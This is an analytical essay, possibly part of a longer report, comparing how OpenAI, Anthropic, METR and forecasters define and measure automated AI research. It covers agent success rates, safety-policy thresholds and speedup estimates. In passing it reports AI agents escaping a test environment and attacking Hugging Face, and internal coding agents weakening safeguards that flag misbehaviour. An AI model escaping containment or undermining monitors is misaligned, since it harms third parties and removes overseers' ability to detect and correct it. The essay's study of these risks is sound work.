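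OpenAI may also intend to supervise the system as a matter of policy, even if it can work alone. Kahn quotes Pachocki's view that the core challenge is reaching automated research "in a way that keeps people a part" of the process, rather than reaching it at all. If a company supervised AI that no longer needed it, that AI could still qualify as an SAR in the AI Futures Model, which compares what AI can do alone with what people can do alone. But the company's research would go more slowly than the label suggests. If checking and approving made up a tenth of the work and stayed at human speed, the overall speedup could not exceed tenfold, by Amdahl's formula.

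OpenAI still aims for March 2028, which is later than some outsiders' forecasts. The AI Futures Project, for example, now expects an SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Altman chose the 2028 date a year before those forecasts, when the company's expectations were modest. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published nine days after the livestream, OpenAI judged its systems closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By October 2026 it was releasing new mathematical results from an internal model. So the 2028 date is better read as a plan from late 2025 than as OpenAI's current estimate.

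### Agent-workdays, tokens and dollars

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure amounts to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. The figure measures activity rather than research, because an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

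By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, or about two agents running around the clock, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* would give each researcher 30 agents, all far faster than people.

Spending grew faster than running time. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and $2,400 a day in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. Part of the increase comes from a switch to more expensive models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes, so AI didn't necessarily do four times as much work for the median researcher.

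OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch's task list, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

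High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens, but token counts are a poor measure of planning. Dropping a project takes one sentence, while writing its code takes thousands of lines, so the share would look small even if agents made many of the decisions. Interviews with researchers for OpenAI's November report are better evidence. The researchers criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

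### What 46% means

OpenAI published its most direct evidence about automation in that November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The report estimated how often agents completed delegated tasks with no human intervention, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
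| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The intern's definition allows for direction, so an unaided success rate is a stricter test than the one OpenAI set. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, and an unaided rate would exclude them.

Neither row covers tasks that take a few days, which are the most demanding part of the definition. In October, doubling task length cut the success rate by about a quarter. If that pattern continued, unaided agents would finish about 20% of tasks that take two to four working days, and agents with help would finish more. This extrapolates from two points, but it suggests OpenAI's claim is true in the weak sense that its agents sometimes complete such tasks.

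The percentages also cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents finish 46% of those, agents do 23% of the work of that length. By Amdahl's formula, all the work of that length then gets done at most 1.3 times as fast, even if the agents take no time. If researchers delegated everything, the limit would be 1.85 times. Neither figure includes the time people spend checking results and redoing failed work, or the experiments that nobody would have run without AI.

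OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. It also changed its method between the two reports, so the November percentages aren't directly comparable with the September charts. For the September charts, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which, as The Rundown AI notes, limits what readers can conclude. If the uncertain cases were mostly failures, the true success rates were lower.

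Success rates varied widely by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. *AI 2027* includes both kinds of work in its first milestone, the superhuman coder, and expects AI to master them before it learns to choose experiments. OpenAI's data suggest that some engineering may take AI a long time to master, perhaps longer than some of the judgement that *AI 2027* leaves for the next milestone. The automated coder (AC) would also need to write serving code, because it has to replace a company's entire coding staff.

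### Priorities, judgement and compute

In September OpenAI said that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Nearly all of this work belongs to Epoch's first group, Decide, and it includes the safety-critical decisions that Epoch's list omits. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company still described humans as central to AI development in November.

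OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as its measures of agent activity, because the work left to people becomes a bottleneck. Compute also limits the pace. In August, researchers who run experiments each ran more than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown significantly, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

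OpenAI got better evidence on compute by accident in August, when signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led the company to restrict work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. This casts some doubt on *AI 2027*'s estimate for the superhuman coder, which relies most on putting idle chips to use. But allocated chips can still sit idle while a team fixes its code, so OpenAI's figures don't settle how much compute was going unused.

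In the November survey of 101 people that Tadepalli drew on, the company's researchers also said how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the newest agents. The median answer was 30%. Under Greenblatt's equation, losing that much compute slows research as much as dividing the staff's speed by 1.34. This implies that the newest agents make researchers about 1.34 times as fast, almost the same as the 1.3 that Tadepalli worked out from their answer about losing colleagues. With the other exponents that Greenblatt finds plausible, the figure would be 1.2 or 2.3. Like Tadepalli's, it leaves out the help that researchers already got from older models.

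Pachocki also expects that as models become harder to monitor, progress will increasingly depend on how confident developers are that they would notice misbehaviour. This has already affected OpenAI, which paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If that came out of the compute for experiments, Greenblatt's equation implies that software research would go about 10% slower. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. The research formulas in the takeoff models have no term for monitoring, so a forecast that is right about AI's abilities could still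 be too early.

### Five times the pace of 2024

OpenAI drew another boundary for automated research in its safety rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a few abilities that could lead to severe harm, including AI's ability to improve itself, and sets two levels for each. It may not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model at the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. The version from April 2025, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026, sets these levels for self-improvement:

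| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Critical, by ability | Works as a superhuman research scientist |
| Critical, by speed | Produces an improvement as large as the one from the model o1 to the model o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeps this up for several months |

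Meeting either of the last two conditions is enough to reach Critical, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The intern has a more junior title than the engineer in the High level, but the two are close in practice, since an agent that finishes three-day engineering jobs for every researcher does much of what a mid-career assistant would do.

The speed condition is demanding. Greenblatt estimates that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress. If so, research on algorithms would have to go seven times as fast for overall progress to go five times as fast, because 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 = 5. With compute on its usual trend, the staff would have to work about 34 times as fast to achieve this. The sevenfold speedup falls between those of the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, which has a progress multiplier of 5, and the superhuman AI researcher, which has a multiplier of 25.

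Speed is easier to check than whether an AI is "superhuman", but it has two weaknesses as a warning. Only a speedup caused by the AI counts, so a company that also got far more chips would have to work out how much of its extra speed came from AI. The condition also takes months to confirm. A company that worked at five times its 2024 pace for three months would make fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone could be sure it had met the condition.

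The wording of the 2028 target therefore affects whether OpenAI's own rules would require it to halt development. If the automated researcher is a superhuman scientist, OpenAI is aiming for the Critical level, at which it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the system still depends on people to direct it, OpenAI could argue that its research is not fully automated and that the Critical level doesn't apply. In its public statements, the company separates the automated researcher, which it wants to build, from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It says it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and that a rapid version may not be worth pursuing.

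### The company as examiner

The LessWrong essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has crossed its thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework, consists of OpenAI's own leaders. In the safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked ability that no outside organization had evaluated. Government institutes in the United States and Britain had tested the model's hacking abilities, and an American one had also examined biological risks. The essay also complains that OpenAI has never said how a superhuman research scientist differs from a model that already beats people at narrow tasks.

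This objection is stronger for the intern than for the safety levels, because the company's incentives differ. A company gains from announcing that it has met a public goal, which favours a loose definition of "intern", but it loses time and money when a model reaches Critical, which favours a strict definition of that level. OpenAI could therefore describe the same research system as an impressive intern in one document and as well short of Critical in another.

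OpenAI's record of applying its Critical threshold to hacking is mixed. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. About five weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, for its hacking abilities. So OpenAI has been willing to apply its strictest label to a product it was about to sell. But outsiders can see a successful attack much more easily than a gradual speedup in research inside a company.

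According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses its models for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this. The company began rewriting the framework in August and could change the self-improvement levels before any model reaches them.

To its credit, OpenAI published a good deal of evidence that weakens its intern announcement, including how often people had to step in and how rarely agents wrote good serving code. It has also said that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, and Pachocki wants outside auditors and governments to enforce frameworks like OpenAI's. But outsiders can't repeat the measurements behind the announcement, because the tasks, the AI classifier and the staff who delegated the work are all inside the company.

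## Anthropic's speed threshold and METR's measurement

Anthropic's safety rules, like OpenAI's, judge automated research partly by how much it speeds up progress, but Anthropic's threshold is much lower. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the pace of 2024. Anthropic's threshold is twice the best pace the company saw before AI contributed much, and on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had reached that pace. Five days earlier, METR had published an outside estimate that put Anthropic's speedup at about 1.9 times.

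### Two ways to cross one line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds concerns AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers several fields, including energy and weapons, but for now Anthropic checks only AI research. Meeting either of two conditions is enough to cross the threshold.

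- **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress "in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic must also have plausible grounds for crediting much of the doubling to automated research or engineering, and not just to more staff or compute. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

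The new pace has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and double the fastest progress it has observed over at least three generations of models without such contributions.

Anthropic defines a doubling as a year in which AI makes as much progress as it would in two years at the baseline. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At double speed, it would rise 81-fold in a year. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one year. Under Greenblatt's equation, the staff would have to work about 7.4 times as fast to achieve that. Greenblatt gives software a larger share of progress than this example does, so his figure for the same doubling is 5.3.

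The acceleration condition does not depend on who picks the experiments. A company could meet it while people made every important decision, provided AI helped enough.

Anthropic's earlier research threshold had two levels, which it introduced in March 2025, according to an update quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. One was AI that could fully automate entry-level research, and the other was AI that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. Anthropic measured the speedup against the average growth rate for 2018 to 2024, which it put at roughly 35-fold a year, so making two years of progress in one year meant increasing effective compute about a thousandfold.

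The current policy has a much higher threshold for substitution, since replacing every researcher is far harder than replacing a beginner. Its threshold for speed is probably lower, if a normal year is anything like the ninefold one in the example. The definition of doubling has also changed. Some readers found the February 2026 wording unclear, and Anthropic rewrote it in April, saying this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

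The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have separate levels for speed and substitution. One is for AI whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other is for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI algorithms, at a competitive cost.

| Company | Speed | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the best pace without significant AI help | Replaces all research scientists and engineers |
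| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | Replaces any team that improves AI algorithms |
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Works as a superhuman research scientist |

Google DeepMind can therefore report that AI has accelerated its research without implying that AI could do the research alone. At Anthropic and OpenAI, either condition is enough to cross the company's threshold, so if the company announces only that it has crossed, outsiders can't tell which condition it met.

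### Eleven weeks inside the company

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

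Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. They did get the models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. Those dates are useful because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or nearly two years of earlier progress per year.

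The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, and the estimate also depends on choices METR had to make. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included other developers' models, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

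It is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above its predecessors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic estimated the speedup at the time as 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. If a larger training run had produced the jump, later models might have returned to roughly the old pace.

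According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no other change, but the unreleased models rule this out. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), to 1.9. But a jump combined with a faster trend is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before matches the data quite well.

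| Way of reading the scores | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about question difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63 after the jump |

Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence they had seen, including the index, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer. The link to messier work is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes differences between the newest models harder to see.

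### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Growth in training compute was the obvious alternative explanation for the speedup. Larger training runs improve models every year, so they could explain an acceleration only if they had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's internal figures for the compute used in each part of training, and it is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the speedup. This also matters for Anthropic's policy, which excludes any doubling that comes only from using more chips.

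The increase could still have several causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. METR thinks factors other than AI had a large influence when the pace picked up in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, a judgement it calls substantially uncertain.

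Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the old pace of 1 gives about 1.7, the speedup from AI alone that the AI Futures Project used when it brought its forecasts forward in November. Treating the causes as multiplying instead of adding gives 1.9^0.8, which is also about 1.7. The figure is much less certain than a single number suggests, because the 1.9 and the 80% are both uncertain estimates.

| Total speedup | AI causes 80% of the increase | AI causes 50% |
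|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.95 |

The total of 1.9 is the relevant number for Anthropic's threshold, because AI has to produce only a substantial part of the doubling.

METR had not ruled out experiment compute as a cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In late November, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, assuming that Anthropic raised experiment compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity.

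Greenblatt's equation, which Tadepalli uses, shows how much difference extra compute could make. For overall progress to go 1.9 times as fast, software progress must go about 2.35 times as fast. That would happen if the staff worked 2.35 times as fast and had 2.35 times as much experiment compute as the old trend would have provided. If the staff sped up that much but compute stayed on trend, overall progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast, so AI's direct help would account for 0.4 of the extra 0.9, or 44%.

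Whether AI caused the other 56% depends partly on definitions. Anthropic may have moved chips to experiments because AI had made the experiments easier to write, in which case AI caused the shift. Under the policy, though, extra compute is one of the "other factors". Forecasters have a more practical reason to separate extra compute from AI's contribution, because a company can't keep moving chips to experiments once nearly all of them are used for that. Someone could reasonably call even a 44% contribution from AI substantial, so Tadepalli's argument weakens forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion more than it weakens the case that Anthropic has met its threshold.

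The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Epoch's index for the whole industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and nostalgebraist traces that change to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not show a similar change until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because the agents of the time were not good enough. So Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

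This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The dispute is over why the pace has stayed high since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the passages Anthropic redacted. The objection also shows that the policy's baseline, the fastest extended progress "we've observed" without significant help from AI, is ambiguous. If that means progress at Anthropic, the baseline is the slower period before October 2025. If it includes OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic is now moving only somewhat faster than the baseline, far from twice as fast.

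### How fast the researchers would have to be

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR regards this as very loose evidence. Under Greenblatt's equation, a true twelvefold gain would make overall progress almost three times as fast, which is more than METR measured.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure from the other direction. Ajeya Cotra, whose *Bio Anchors* report supplied the compute estimates for the Full Takeoff Model, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument goes like this:

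1. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute stays on trend, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so each further improvement takes more work. AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new speed.
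4. Anthropic has kept up the faster pace for months, so the gain in labour today may be around tenfold.

Cotra says this is very uncertain. A tenfold gain in this sense is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

The third step distinguishes a brief burst of progress from a lasting acceleration. In the AI Futures Model, a permanent but constant boost to research also gives a lead that eventually stops growing. So if AI is the main reason progress has stayed near double speed, its usefulness must have been rising quickly.

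Other estimates differ widely. METR (2026) calculated in July that if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, an eightfold rise in code output makes the researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Under Greenblatt's equation, this would raise overall progress by a factor of only about 1.5. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic estimated with Mythos Preview that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Its staff reported a gain of about fourfold, so doubling progress would take a gain of around 40-fold. Greenblatt's equation would give that figure if labour had a weight of about 0.25 instead of 0.55.

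If Anthropic was right at the time, even the twelvefold gain in the October polls would fall far short of a doubling, and most of the acceleration METR measured would need another explanation. If Cotra is right, Anthropic had set the requirement much too high and was slow to recognise how close it was to meeting it. The measured speedup is some evidence for Cotra's view, but it isn't conclusive while the share that comes from AI is in dispute.

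### What the public can't check

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and mark where they depended on redacted material, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

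That is a plausible reason, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be useful to any competitor. But it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important claims, including the one about AI's share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The public version also omits the analysis behind that finding. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, and METR had not reached a conclusion on it.

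### Whether Anthropic had crossed it

Anthropic's early safety reports paid more attention to whether AI could replace researchers than to how much it could speed up research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Its argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

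By August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because models were scoring near the top of its most concrete tests.

The private version of the August report gave a central estimate closer to the threshold, at just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calculated from the report's numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low at the time, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic,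 leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic changed its public position in late October and early November, in the filings required for its public share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

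| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | Speedup below 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic, share filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, review of the August report | Plausibly crossed by July, but probably not |
| 6 November | Cotra | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though this is uncertain |
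| 10 November | Anthropic, share filing | Met, because of expected progress |

The last two entries are consistent, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole company. Cotra and Anthropic also disagree less than they seem to, because Cotra relies on progress that METR had already measured and Anthropic on progress it expects. The index can't prove Cotra right or wrong. Its estimate is 1.9, but the true figure could easily be 1.4 or 2.8, which leaves open whether it is above or below 2.

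The words "or expect" let Anthropic act without waiting for that proof. By the time a new model scores highly on a benchmark, the research that produced it is over. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and it redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's report.

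Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if the threshold is met. It plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish reports that outsiders review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as controls that would prevent even a chief executive from misusing their company's internal AI, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following these on its own. OpenAI's Critical level is harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold, but if a model reached it, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

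### The share of the work that AI does

Anthropic doesn't claim to have met the substitution condition and thinks Mythos 5.2 is not close to meeting it. The best public evidence is the chart in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which sorts the company's research tasks by degree of automation. Anthropic publishes the chart alongside measures of how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute, and it plans to let independent evaluators monitor these numbers from inside the company.

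Claude rated its own work as reaching level 4 on Epoch's scale for 26% of the tasks by August 2026, and level 5 for none. METR likewise found from interviews that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

A chart like this doesn't show how fast research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to 1.35 times. If it did the 90% of tasks at level 3 or above instantly, the limit would be 10 times. METR's figure of 1.9 lies between the two, and where a company falls depends on how much time people still spend directing, joining and checking the work.

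The chart is more useful for tracking change. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated it and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The level 4 figures rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and a straight line through them would pass half of all tasks in about February 2027 and reach all of them around the start of 2028. Neither projection is much help in forecasting level 5, which full substitution would require, because the level 5 figures are all zero.

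## One research organisation judged by every definition

This section applies every definition to the same hypothetical AI company, called the lab here. The lab's AI writes, tests and runs all the code, so quickly that nobody waits for it. People still choose the experiments and decide what the results mean. The lab's compute triples every year, as it did before the AI arrived, and chipmakers design and produce its chips as before. Before the AI arrived, better algorithms and data made training three times as efficient every year, so half of the lab's progress came from compute and half from software.

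Several definitions depend on speed, so this example assumes the lab has a progress multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for a superhuman coder. Training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so overall progress is three times as fast. These numbers and the calculations based on them illustrate how the definitions relate to one another and don't predict what any real company will do.

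### The lab against fifteen definitions

| Definition | Has the lab met it? | What the definition leaves out | What may grow | Clock or comparison starts from | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | No, coding is too small a share of the world's work | Physical work | Everything, with AI's help | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | 2043 (forecast) |
| GATE | No | No part of the economy | Everything, through spending | – | 2034 (model output) |
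| Software-only models | No, people choose the experiments | Chips and money | Software | AI doing all software research | None |
| *AI 2027*, superhuman coder | Yes, if it has the speed and numbers | Choosing experiments, chips | Software | This milestone | March 2027 (assumption) |
| *AI 2027*, superhuman AI researcher | No | Chips | Software | Superhuman coder | July 2027 (forecast) |
| AI Futures Model, automated coder | Yes | Choosing experiments, chip design | Software, and chips at preset rates | This milestone | November 2027 to January 2030 (forecasts of August 2026) |
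| AI Futures Model, superhuman AI researcher | No | Chip design and production | Software, and chips at preset rates | Automated coder | Probably 2027 (forecast of November 2026) |
| Manifold, mostly autonomous research | No | Speed | Anything | – | 11% chance by June 2027 (forecast) |
| Metaculus, general AI | Unknown | AI research | Anything | – | April 2030 (forecast) |
| METR's pilot survey, tripled progress | Only just, after two years | Who does the research | Anything | The 2018–2024 pace | 20% chance before 2029 (experts' forecast) |
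| OpenAI, research intern | Yes | Choosing questions, speed | Anything | – | September 2026 (report) |
| OpenAI, automated researcher | Probably not | Unclear | Anything | – | March 2028 (target) |
| OpenAI, Critical level by speed | No, it needs a factor of 5 | Who chooses the experiments | Only AI's contribution counts | The 2024 pace | None |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Yes | Who chooses the experiments | Anything, if AI causes much of the speedup | Best pace before much AI help | November 2026 (report) |
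| Anthropic, substitution | No, the scientists remain | Speed, chips | Anything | – | None |

The lab meets four of the fifteen definitions, and would meet METR's after two years if its earlier pace matched the 2018–2024 average. It could announce that it had crossed a threshold for automated AI research while still employing all its scientists.

The sources also differ on when takeoff starts. By the definitions in *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, the lab's takeoff has just begun. By Forethought's, it hasn't started, although the lab is already progressing three times as fast as before. Epoch AI similarly argues that an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation, because AI would already be giving researchers a lot of help.

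Some of these verdicts would change if the lab's AI coded no faster than the engineers it replaced. The lab would then have an automated coder but not a superhuman one, and progress would hardly speed up.

The lab may also not need people to choose its experiments, though it keeps its scientists because its research goes better with them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder working without human guidance would still be worth more than OpenBrain's median researcher, because its engineering would make up for its weaker taste, but less than one at the 90th percentile. So the lab's AI might already count as better than the average researcher, which is the standard in another of Manifold's questions.

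### Converting one speed into another

If half of progress comes from training compute, and compute stays on its usual trend, then

overall acceleration = ½ × progress multiplier + ½

Software provided half of the lab's progress at its old pace. Multiplying software progress by 5 while the other half stays the same makes overall progress 3 times as fast. Software then accounts for 2.5 of the 3, or 83% of progress.

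The table also shows the result if software accounts for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt estimates, and how fast the staff would have to work under Greenblatt's equation.

| Progress multiplier | Overall acceleration, half from software | Overall acceleration, two thirds from software | Staff speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
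| 5 | 3 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 9 | 5 | 6.3 | over 30 |
| 25 | 13 | 17 | over 30 |

With an equal split, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup (1.9) corresponds to a multiplier of 2.8, and AI's part of that speedup (1.7) corresponds to 2.4. Anthropic's doubling requires a multiplier of 3, and OpenAI's Critical level requires 9. The worked example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same equal split as the lab. Greenblatt's split lowers the multiplier needed for a doubling to 2.5. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring a staff speed of about 8, compared with Greenblatt's own figure of 5.3.

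Converting "AI does all the coding" into any of these speeds is harder, because the share of work that AI does is not a measure of speed. Greenblatt lists it separately from three kinds of speedup: staff working X times as fast, a company having X times as many staff, and last week's work taking X times as long without AI. The last measure can mislead, because people give AI tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand.

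In the METR calculation, Thomas Kwa took the square root of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to get a 2.8-fold rise in productivity. Kwa found that the result hardly depends on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work, staying between about 2.6 and 3.1 over a wide range of assumptions.

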